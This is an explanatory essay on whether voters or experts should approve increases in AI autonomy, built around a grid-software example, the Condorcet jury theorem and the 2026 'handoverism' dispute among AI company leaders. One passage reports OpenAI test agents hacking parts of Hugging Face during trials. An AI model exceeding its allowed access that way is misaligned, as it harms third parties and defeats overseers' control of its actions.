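# Should Voters or Experts Authorize AI Autonomy? Epistemic Democracy and Epistocracy Compared

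## The decision to be made and the two theories of who should make it

AI systems increasingly work as agents. A person sets a goal and the software takes the steps, which may include writing and running code, sending messages or changing settings on other machines. A system's autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. A company might let a coding agent edit files but not publish them, then let it publish them too some months later. Each proposed increase in autonomy requires an approval decision, in which someone allows, refuses, limits or delays it.

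Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether ordinary citizens or knowledgeable people make better political decisions. AI autonomy is a hard case for both sides because the questions are technical and the consequences can fall on people who never dealt with the system.

### A request to run the grid's software

The control rooms and substations of a national electricity grid run on software that needs constant changes, from security patches to new settings for the relays that cut off a damaged line. Suppose an AI system already writes these changes and tests them on a simulated copy of the grid. An engineer then reads each one and either installs it or sends it back. The developer now asks for permission to let the system install changes on the real grid without a person approving each one.

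The main argument in favor is speed. A patch for a newly discovered security hole may sit for days in an engineer's queue, and attackers can exploit the hole in the meantime. The argument against is that one bad change, copied to hundreds of substations before anyone notices, could black out a region.

The approving body could grant or refuse autonomy outright, limit the permission to security patches or to changes that operators can reverse within a minute, or delay the decision until the system has worked under supervision for another year. It could err by approving autonomy that turns out to be unsafe, or by refusing autonomy that would have been safe and useful, leaving the grid open to attacks that a faster system would have stopped.

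The body must choose before it can know which mistake, if either, it is making, and testing only partly reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the system makes 1,000 trial changes without a serious fault. A system with a true fault rate of 3 in 1,000 would still pass such a trial about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), so the clean record does not firmly rule out that rate. On a grid that needs 10,000 changes a year, that rate would mean about 30 serious faults a year. To rule out more than one a year with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials, or three years' worth of changes. Even then, the result would hold only if the simulated grid behaves like the real one and nobody is trying to trick the system.

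Trials can also do damage. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If the body refuses, however, nobody observes what the system would have done, so a wrong refusal may never be detected.

The result comes too late to help check the decision, so anyone setting up the process has to judge which kind of body is more likely to get such a decision right.

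### Epistemic democracy and epistocracy

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy's tendency to reach correct decisions is part of what justifies it. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The view needs a correctness standard, which makes a decision right or wrong regardless of who made it or how. In the case of the grid request, there must be a right answer for voters to find.

Defenders of epistemic democracy give different reasons for trusting the many. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which shows that a majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than wrong. Joshua Cohen, in a 1986 article that shaped the modern view, treated a vote as a statement of belief about which policy is correct, whereas others had treated it as a preference.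 David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that democratic decisions bind us partly because democratic procedures do better than chance, and better than any rival that all reasonable points of view could accept. Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that many ordinary people reasoning together tend to outdo a few very able ones because they bring more cognitive diversity, meaning more ways of representing a problem and searching for answers.

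Epistocracy is rule in which the law distributes political power according to knowledge or competence. Estlund coined the word for a position he rejects. Plato, in the *Republic*, compared the state to a ship and held that steering it is a skill that should be left to those who have mastered it. In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed giving almost every adult a vote but giving the educated several. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), argues that citizens have a right to competent government and that an electorate violates this right when it decides incompetently. Mill also thought that free public argument corrects error, so epistemic democrats also claim him.

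Both camps agree that political decisions can be right or wrong and that this matters to who should make them, but they disagree about who gets them right. Their differences in practice are easy to overstate. A country does not become an epistocracy by letting a nuclear regulator license reactors, as long as the voters' representatives can rewrite the regulator's mandate or replace its members. An expert panel on the grid request would come close to epistocracy only if its decision were final and nobody answerable to the public could change that.

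### Four bodies that could decide

"Let the public decide" and "leave it to the experts" each cover several arrangements, and an argument for one arrangement may not support another.

In a mass vote, such as a referendum, every eligible citizen could vote on the grid request. Millions would do so, most after little study, since each knows that one ballot will hardly change the result. A legislature is a far smaller group that voters elect and can remove. Its members may know no more about grid software than their constituents do, but they have staff, can summon the developer to a hearing, and can attach conditions to their approval. They also belong to parties and want to win the next election.

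A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and then make recommendations or decisions. It resembles a jury but is usually much larger. Its members start out knowing no more than the referendum voters, but they spend days on the one question and can cross-examine engineers. However, they are not elected and voters cannot remove them.

Members of an expert panel are chosen for what they know, but several kinds of knowledge are relevant. Power engineers understand how a fault spreads from one line to the next, machine-learning researchers understand how AI systems fail, and security specialists understand how attackers would target this system. The developer's own staff probably know the system best, but they gain if the answer is yes. Whoever picks the panel decides which of these kinds of knowledge counts most, and that choice may determine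 the outcome.

### Deciding well and having the right to decide

Whether a body decides well is a separate question from whether it has a right to decide. If a group of retired grid engineers had judged every software change of the past decade correctly, their record would be an excellent reason to ask their advice, but it would not by itself give them authority over everyone else's electricity. As Estlund puts it in his reply to epistocrats, being right does not make someone the boss. An electorate may have every right to decide a matter and still decide it badly.

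Some philosophers, including Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano, rest democracy on the second claim alone. They hold that its authority comes from treating citizens as equals, whatever the quality of its decisions. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) makes a similar argument, objecting that private AI firms now make choices of constitutional importance behind closed doors. It adds that "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship," so the firms' good intentions do not answer the objection.

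The philosopher Fabienne Peter gives an example that instead favors experts. A town must decide on a new bridge, the only thing that matters is whether the bridge will stand, and the town engineer can work that out. A vote on its stability would be pointless and possibly dangerous. The two theories differ here largely over how much the grid request resembles the bridge. Nobody has a settled method for calculating how an AI system will behave over years of unsupervised work, and stability may not be the only thing that matters.

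Evidence about accuracy cannot by itself establish who has the right to decide, but it is relevant because epistemic democrats and epistocrats both hold that a body's right to decide depends partly on its reliability. Someone choosing a body to approve AI autonomy has to check both its reliability and its right to decide.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI that far surpasses human intelligence), a bolder version of the grid request. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had set out the theme in a Harvard lecture in October. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share it because of an "intuition that it is inevitable", not because they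 think it is good, and The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that he despises it. The published version, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), includes a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Teslo used a less flattering name for this position, "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. The most explicit defense she quotes is from the essayist Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the ones they intended, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and where most of humanity's consent comes in. Her questions correspond to the previous section's two claims, one about getting the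 decision right and the other about the right to make it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a *New York Times* conference in November that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He also called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for giving up any say over what comes after. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither man named Anthropic. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

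On November 25, the news outlet Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported that, on a "common view" among Anthropic's staff, people ought to let superintelligent systems make some decisions for them. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the argument that once AI has shown that it outperforms people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, keeping those decisions in human hands is unreasonable and perhaps morally wrong. This argument is epistocratic in form. Proponents compare it to the case for self-driving cars, in which people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains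 its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security would justify trading away "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro, he drew a comparison with the old argument over autocracy, that people should not give up self-rule just because a ruler would be more efficient. He distinguished governing society, which he would not hand to AI, from completing a task. A second article by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), gives his examples of tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug, and writing software from start to finish. There he called his view mixed, though he thought more AI agency was "clearly desirable in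 many cases". He also accepted that society may want limits on AI that builds its own successors.

The denial is mostly consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. The headline and critics used the phrase "free will", but the view Mills reported was about "some" decision-making power. In February Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits his distinction if those cases are tasks. Mills notes that he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. There he is making a claim about rights and conceding that AI may decide more accurately. A 2024 remark is less alarming than it sounds, because he was talking about who would direct research in a laboratory when he predicted, according to The Straits Times, that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around.

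Critics disagree about how far to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his public record. Mowshowitz objects that no AI company has a workable alternative to handover, other than not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

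Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that humans should stay in charge, but they say much less about which humans. The grid request would fall on the task side of Amodei's line, and a company could call it a routine product decision. When Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic favored different decision-makers. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted the AI labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Amodei was proposing rules that would give regulators more power over the most advanced models, according to Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI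 models reach the market* (2026).

Neither proposal puts the decision to the public directly. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) thinks this is the real omission: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He quotes Amodei as saying in February that representative government might one day have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but not yet, "because the legislative process is so slow". Lovely then asked Amodei whether any public, through a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, would choose to allow AI that improves itself. Lovely plainly expects the answer to be no. He may well be right, but even if the public would vote no, that wouldn't settle whether no is the correct answer.

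## Separate the factual questions from the value questions

Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would choose to allow AI that improves itself. That is a yes-or-no question, and a ballot on the grid request would be one too. To answer either, a voter has to settle at least five smaller questions, and someone who is good at answering one of them may be no better than anyone else at answering another.

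### Five questions inside one approval

| Question | In the grid case | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the system to fail? | Serious faults per 10,000 changes, including while someone is attacking it | Fact |
| How bad would failure be? | How many people lose power and for how long; how a death compares with a day's lost work | Both |
| What do we gain if it works? | How many attacks faster patches would stop; how much that is worth | Both |
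| How much risk is acceptable? | Whether one regional blackout a century is a fair price for faster patches | Value |
| Who bears the risk? | Which regions would lose power; whether that is fair to them | Both |

Even the first question involves a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which faults count as serious. Once that is decided, the first question, unlike the fourth, is a matter for testing and engineering.

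Suppose two members of the approving body, Ana and Ben, accept the same forecast. If the system works alone, there is a 1% chance each year that a bad change blacks out the north, where 5 million people live, for a day. If engineers keep approving every change, there is a 20% chance each year that attackers use an unpatched security flaw to black out a port city of 400,000 for a day. Autonomy would remove that second risk. On average, people would lose 50,000 person-days of power a year with autonomy (1% of 5 million) and 80,000 without it (20% of 400,000).

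Ana counts every person-day the same and votes yes. Ben objects that the north gains nothing from faster patches, since attackers have no interest in it, and he thinks harm to people who gain nothing should count double. By his count, the harm from autonomy comes to 100,000 person-days, so he votes no. Neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

More testing might still lead Ana and Ben to agree. If it showed that the chance of a northern blackout was below 0.8%, Ben would vote yes too, and if it showed that the chance was above 1.6%, Ana would vote no. Their different values lead them to vote differently only when the chance is between those two figures.

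Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe a similar choice in software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. A stricter setting means jailing more people who would not have reoffended, and a laxer one means freeing more who will. Stone and Mittelstadt expect reasonable people to disagree about the balance, partly because the relevant facts are disputed, such as how prison affects someone's chances of finding work. Even a statistician who could measure both error rates perfectly would have no special authority to decide how many errors of one kind are worth one of the other.

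AI companies mostly do not state how likely or how severe a harm they would accept, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Many also measure risk against a baseline, but they choose different ones, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose an AI system causes four serious faults a year. Using it looks like an improvement if engineers working without AI cause five, but reckless if engineers who check the AI's work let through only one. Some researchers want the public to help set the criteria for acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on this point and found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what level of risk would be acceptable.

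### What would make an answer correct

Ana or Ben can be right only if there is a standard of correctness for their disagreement, and all three theories about voters and experts need such a standard. The jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong, which is meaningless if no answer is right. The argument that diverse groups outperform able ones compares groups by the quality of their solutions, so it needs a way to rank solutions. Epistocrats need a standard too, because nobody can know more than others about a question that has no answer.

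Several kinds of fact could determine which answer is correct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Some are logical, such as whether a piece of code can ever open two particular circuit breakers at once. Others are empirical, such as the system's fault rate, which has a true value even while nobody knows it. Experts and voters can be more or less accurate about both kinds.

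Moral facts are more controversial, and some philosophers doubt that they exist. If there is a fact about how much the north's losses should count, then Ana or Ben is mistaken, even though no engineer could say which. If there is no such fact, Ana and Ben just want different things. A vote might still be a fair way to choose between them, but it could not be accurate because there would be no correct answer.

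We can avoid this dispute by using a standard that society has constructed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a standard would serve the jury theorem just as well, provided that it was in place before the decision. Many North American grid planners already use one for power plants, under which a shortage of generation should cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years. That standard does not cover software faults, but a legislature could adopt a similar one before the developer's request arrives. Voters could then be right or wrong about whether the system meets it. If they made up the standard while voting, the majority would be right by definition, and we would learn nothing from its accuracy.

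In politics, the more common problem is a question that people can read in two ways. The encyclopedia gives the example of a presidential election, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The ballot question "Should AI run the grid's software?" would have the same defect. Suppose that of 100 voters, 55 take it to mean "Would the AI be safer than the present arrangement?" and answer yes by 38 to 17. The other 45 take it to mean "Should a machine have this much power?" and answer no by 35 to 10. The proposal loses by 52 to 48. A newspaper might report that the public thinks the system unsafe, although more than two-thirds of the voters who considered safety thought the AI would be safer. The jury theorem could apply to either question alone, but not to the combined vote.

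### When nobody can show whose values are right

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) addresses the case where society has not agreed on a standard. The paper is about the values that developers build into AI systems, not approval decisions, and the experts it discusses are experts in ethics. Even so, much of its argument applies to Ana and Ben.

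One argument for democracy starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, as do rival ethical theories. On this view, the sensible response is to be unsure what is right, and also unsure whether there is a single right answer or any way to find it. If we were sure, we could justify a rule to the people it binds by showing them that it is correct. Because we are not, democrats propose a political justification instead, which is that everyone affected had a say.

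Some democrats also claim that the people's answer would be more accurate, and they cite the jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties. First, ethicists could vote among themselves and cite the same theorem. Second, the theorem assumes that there is a fact about which values are right, but doubt about such facts was part of the reason for turning to democracy.

They call this a tension, but it isn't a contradiction, because someone could be unsure whether moral facts exist and still think that a majority would probably find them if they did. But she would need some reason to believe that most people are right about values more often than wrong, and it is hard to see what evidence could show this when nobody can check the answers.

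The democrats' complaint about coercion is stronger, at least for the national grid, because households cannot switch to another one. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody if its owner can easily use a different assistant or walk to the shop. With assistants, experts could therefore avoid the charge of coercion by making sure that people can choose from several differently designed systems.

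Experts might instead justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Under one such rule, they would weight each moral view by how likely it is to be right, then pick the option with the best weighted score. Autonomy is better by 30,000 person-days on Ana's count and worse by 20,000 on Ben's. If the two scales are comparable, a body that gave Ana's view more than a 40% chance of being right should approve autonomy. But Ana and Ben would then disagree about whether her view is that likely to be right.

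Defenders of democracy have a similar problem, since any voting procedure already assumes values, such as equality, that some of the people affected may reject. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that both approaches may be insufficient on their own. They mention combining the two, for example by asking the public which considerations matter and letting experts add any that people have missed, but they leave open when such combinations would work.

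### Do laypeople misjudge risks or weigh them differently?

Ana and Ben share a forecast, but when experts and the public disagree about a technology, it is often unclear whether they differ over facts, values or both. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) describes a comparison that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s. The public ranked radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites among its top health worries, but the agency's experts rated neither a high concern. The experts did rate indoor radon high, while the public put it near the bottom.

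The psychologist Paul Slovic did much of the research on the causes of such gaps and reviewed the field in *Perception of risk* (1987). In an early study, he and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a civic club and risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

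Slovic found that laypeople make large errors about how many people die from different causes. They overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide, underestimate deaths from diabetes and stroke, and wrongly believe that homicide kills more people than suicide. He attributes these errors partly to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be common if they can easily recall an example.

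Errors like these do not explain the result for nuclear power. The students and League members ranked it the riskiest item on the list, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year. They did expect far more deaths in a disastrous year, which is partly a belief about facts. But most of the other items had little potential for disaster, so expected disasters could explain only some of the ratings.

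Slovic concluded that "risk" means more to laypeople than a number of deaths. For the same number of deaths, they find a hazard worse if they dread it, if it could kill many people at once, or if those exposed did not choose it and cannot control it. They also consider whether it is new, falls unfairly on some people, or threatens future generations. Slovic called this a "rival rationality" that deserves experts' respect. A US National Academies guide to risk controversies has a heading with a similar point, that laypeople and experts "are solving different problems". An AI system that changes the grid's software unsupervised would probably rate badly on several of these features, whatever its fault rate.

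Sunstein, a legal scholar, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Slovic's work. He points out that the researchers supplied the list of features, and that people who already fear something will naturally rate it as dreadful and uncontrollable. He adds that the features cannot explain some of the rankings. In one study, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th of 90 hazards, and it is hard to see how smoking is so much less voluntary or fair than using marijuana. A simpler explanation is that they thought smoking killed many people and marijuana few.

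Sunstein also draws on Howard Margolis, another critic of Slovic's approach, who argues that laypeople often notice a hazard but overlook what they would lose by removing it. New York parents demanded that schools remove their asbestos, although experts considered the risk small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents changed their minds.

If Sunstein is right, a frightened public mostly needs better information, and policy should follow the experts on matters of fact. But he also leaves room for values. He thinks it is reasonable to take special care over dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or fall mainly on children, and he calls experts who consider only the number of lives at stake "genuinely obtuse".

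His objection about the list is less persuasive for nuclear power than for marijuana. The experts in Slovic's early study rated nuclear power much as laypeople did for dread, control and potential for catastrophe, yet they did not consider it especially risky. Fear can hardly have produced their ratings. They seem to have recognized the same features but not counted them as part of risk. *Risk and Reason*, which reviews a later book by Sunstein for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that to hand these decisions to cost-benefit experts, he must show that the experts are right as well as that the public is wrong.

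Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and two colleagues later argued that facts and values cannot be separated so neatly. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of another of Sunstein's books, they proposed that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that this is another error caused by the limits of human reasoning. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews shape experts' judgments of risk too, and that anyone truly committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's judgments.

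A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave people a table of results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers interpreted it more accurately. When it was about gun control, skill with numbers helped mainly those whose politics favored the correct answer. It is not clear that AI autonomy will divide people in this way, but if it does, printing the factual question separately on a ballot will not stop voters' values from influencing their answers.

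Sunstein suggested asking people for their estimates directly to see whether these explain their fears, and anyone setting up an approval process could adapt this test. Before a vote on the grid request, officials could ask a sample of voters how many blackouts they expect the system to cause and, separately, how many they would accept. If voters expect fifty times as many as the engineers do but would accept the engineers' figure, the dispute is about facts. If they expect the same number as the engineers and still want to refuse the request, more briefings on the fault rate are unlikely to change their minds.

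### Four jobs for a citizens' assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, uses a similar separation to identify which tasks in AI governance suit a citizens' assembly. One is stating values, including how much risk society is willing to accept and for what purpose. This task requires judgment about common aims and isn't urgent, so an assembly's slowness is an advantage. Xiyue's example is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should carry the burden.

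Specialists should diagnose technical incidents. If substations start dropping off the grid, somebody has to find the cause within hours, but an assembly may need months of meetings. Its members would usually lack the necessary knowledge, and showing them the details of the fault could help attackers repeat it.

Choosing an emergency response is harder to assign, because it has to be quick but stay within limits that the public accepts. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits in advance and that officials act within them. For instance, the assembly might agree that operators may cut power to factories, but not to hospitals, to save the rest of the grid.

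Afterwards, an assembly could compare what the institutions did with the norms that it or others had set, and judge whether they had acted legitimately. This judgment can also wait for careful discussion, though the members would have to rely on the specialists' account of what went wrong. That reliance is a serious weakness if the specialists work for the body under review.

Xiyue's case rests on what each job requires and doesn't cover how well real assemblies have done such work. The list also omits the approval decision, which comes before any incident and needs both a forecast and a value judgment. An assembly could supply the value judgment by saying how many hours without power it would accept and whether the north's hours should count double. It would have to be that specific, because if it said only that the system must be "safe", the engineers would end up choosing between Ana's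 view and Ben's, perhaps without noticing.

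## Estimate how reliable a majority would be: the Condorcet jury theorem

After a legislature or a citizens' assembly decides how much risk to accept, whether a system stays within that limit is a question of fact. Suppose the legislature allows grid software at most one serious fault per 10,000 changes. The approving body could ask a panel of engineers or the whole electorate whether the developer's system meets that standard. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a way to estimate how often a majority of each group would answer correctly.

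### The theorem and its assumptions

The estimate starts from competence, the probability that a person's judgment on a given question is correct. Condorcet assumed that a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, and that every member has the same competence, which is above one half. He also assumed that members' judgments are independent, so whether one member is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The theorem also takes for granted that people vote sincerely, for the option they believe is correct. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

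For n members with competence p, where n is odd so that there are no ties, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n.

Here h is the number of members who answer correctly, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h members out of n. The formula adds the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the members are right. If three members each have a 0.6 probability of being right, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

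Larger groups do better because of the law of large numbers. Under these assumptions, each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability p. The share of correct tosses can be far from p after a few tosses, but it settles close to p after many. With 100 voters at 0.51, the share of correct votes typically differs from 51% by about 5 percentage points, so the wrong side often wins. With 10,000 voters, it typically differs by only half a point, and the wrong side wins only if the share falls more than one point below 51%.

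Voters may vote against their own evidence even when they all want the right answer. Suppose an engineer on an 11-member panel has evidence suggesting that the system is safe. Her vote matters only if the other ten split five to five, which would mean that five competent colleagues have seen signs of danger. She may think approval too risky when the evidence favors safety by only six to five, and so vote no. If all the others reason as she does, the panel will unanimously refuse approval even if every member's evidence favors it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such tactical voting is unlikely in a large electorate. One vote will hardly ever decide the result, so even a slight preference for voting honestly outweighs the tactical reasons not to.

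### Eleven experts and ten thousand voters

The formula gives these probabilities that a majority is right:

| Competence of each member | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members | 10,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 47.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.51 | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.60 | 75.3% | 97.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

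A majority vote among eleven experts, each with a competence of 0.8, is right about 98.8% of the time. A majority vote among 10,001 voters who are each barely more accurate than a coin flip comes close to that, and about 13,000 such voters would match it. A national referendum has millions of voters, so on these assumptions it would beat the panel.

If the voters' competence is 0.49, however, a majority of 10,001 of them is right only 2.3% of the time. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states that when competence is below one half, every increase in the size of the group makes the majority less reliable. The comparison between voters and experts therefore depends much more on whether the voters' competence is above or below one half than on the experts' exact competence, since a panel of 11 experts at 0.7 would still be right 92% of the time. Yet the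 difference between 0.51 and 0.49 is only two voters in a hundred, and no poll could detect it on a question whose answer nobody yet knows.

A smaller body can make up for its size by learning. If a citizens' assembly of 101 people spent enough time with the engineers to raise its members' competence from 0.51 to 0.60, it would be about as reliable as 10,001 voters with a competence of 0.51.

The theorem applies to experts as well as ordinary citizens. If each expert has a 0.8 probability of being right, a single expert is wrong one time in five, while the majority of a panel of 11 is wrong about one time in 86. But the theorem also implies that if training has given most experts the same false belief about how AI systems fail, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

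### When some members know more than others

Members of real groups are rarely equally reliable. Suppose a panel of three decides by majority, and one member has a 0.9 probability of being right while the other two each have 0.6. The two weaker members wrongly outvote the best one 14.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) and correct her only 3.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). The panel is right 79.2% of the time, so it would do better to let her decide alone.

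Adding less able members can also make a larger group less accurate. If ten members at 0.6 join the panel of 11 experts at 0.8, the panel's accuracy falls from 98.8% to 97.9%. A large enough group can still be more accurate than a more able individual, since a majority of 51 members at 0.6 is right 92.6% of the time and a single expert at 0.9 is right 90% of the time. But adding members doesn't reliably improve accuracy when each new member is less able than the last.

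The rule holds again if organizers draw the whole group by lot, as they do for a citizens' assembly, from a population in which everyone's competence is above one half. The members of a larger group are then no less competent on average than those of a smaller one.

For very large groups, average competence is nearly all that matters. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) showed that if average competence stays above one half, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, however unevenly its members share that competence. If the average is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. If it is exactly one half, the probability of a correct majority ends up between 39% and 61%, depending on how competence is spread.

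This pattern can fail in small groups. Owen and colleagues give the example of a group with one member who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. Their average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time.

### Would voters be right more often than not?

An electorate can have an average competence of 0.51 even if almost everyone is guessing. Suppose 3% of voters know the answer, 1% hold a false belief that leads them to the wrong answer, and the other 96% guess. The guessers are right half the time, so average competence is 0.03 + 0.48 = 0.51. If instead 1% know and 3% are mistaken, the average is 0.49. The guessers' votes largely cancel out, so the result depends on whether informed voters outnumber mistaken ones.

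On an unfamiliar technical question, few people will know the answer. That would do little harm if everyone else guessed at random, because their votes would roughly cancel out. But voters usually rely on what they have heard, and many of them have heard the same thing.

In the grid case, the best-known fact of the campaign might be that the system made 1,000 trial changes without a serious fault. Many voters would conclude that it meets the standard of one fault per 10,000 changes. But a system with one serious fault per 1,000 changes, ten times the limit, would produce the same clean record more than a third of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). If the developer's system is like that, everyone who relies on the record will vote the wrong way. If 20% of voters did so and the rest guessed, average competence would fall to 0.4, and a large electorate would almost certainly approve a system that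 does not meet the standard.

Some other voters may distrust any machine that acts alone. In this case they would vote correctly, although for a bad reason, and offset the others' mistaken votes. If the system did meet the standard, they would vote incorrectly for the same reason. An electorate's competence can therefore be above one half when the right answer is no and below it when the right answer is yes, or the reverse. We could infer little about which of these is true from the electorate's record on other questions.

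Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, argue in a handbook chapter that competence below one half is unstable, because a voter who finds out that she is usually wrong can become usually right by reversing her judgments. That might work for someone who bets on football every week and sees the results, but a voter on AI autonomy gets few results to learn from, especially when autonomy is refused.

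The size of the majority does not show whether it is right either. Goodin and Estlund point out that if the theorem's assumptions hold and a large electorate splits 60 to 40, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40. The count alone cannot show which. The approving body could infer from a landslide for approval that something had pushed voters strongly in one direction, but the cause could be sound engineering or a memorable advertisement.

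Real elections also give a reason to distrust the near-certainties in the table. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) discusses an objection by Barnett, who imagines an election in which each voter has a 50.5% chance of choosing the stronger candidate. With 500,000 voters, the weaker candidate would win or tie less than once in a trillion elections. Yet close elections are common. Either voters are almost exactly balanced in one election after another, or they do not choose independently. The second explanation is more plausible, and Karge responds with a model in which some voters follow an opinion leader.

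### Weighting votes by competence

When a group's members differ in competence, giving the more competent members more weight can sometimes make the group more accurate than either a simple majority or its best member. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group with two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the strongest members alone. If the two strongest decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when those two disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

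Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, and independently Shapley, found the general rule behind this example. If votes are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the most accurate method weights each member's vote by the log-odds of her competence, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that she votes correctly.

The reason is that a vote from someone with competence p multiplies the odds that her choice is correct by p/(1 − p). Suppose a member at 0.9 votes yes and two at 0.6 vote no. Her vote multiplies the odds in favor of yes by 9, and each of theirs divides them by 1.5. The result is 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so yes is four times as likely to be correct as no. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights like votes.

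| Competence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.49 | −0.04 |

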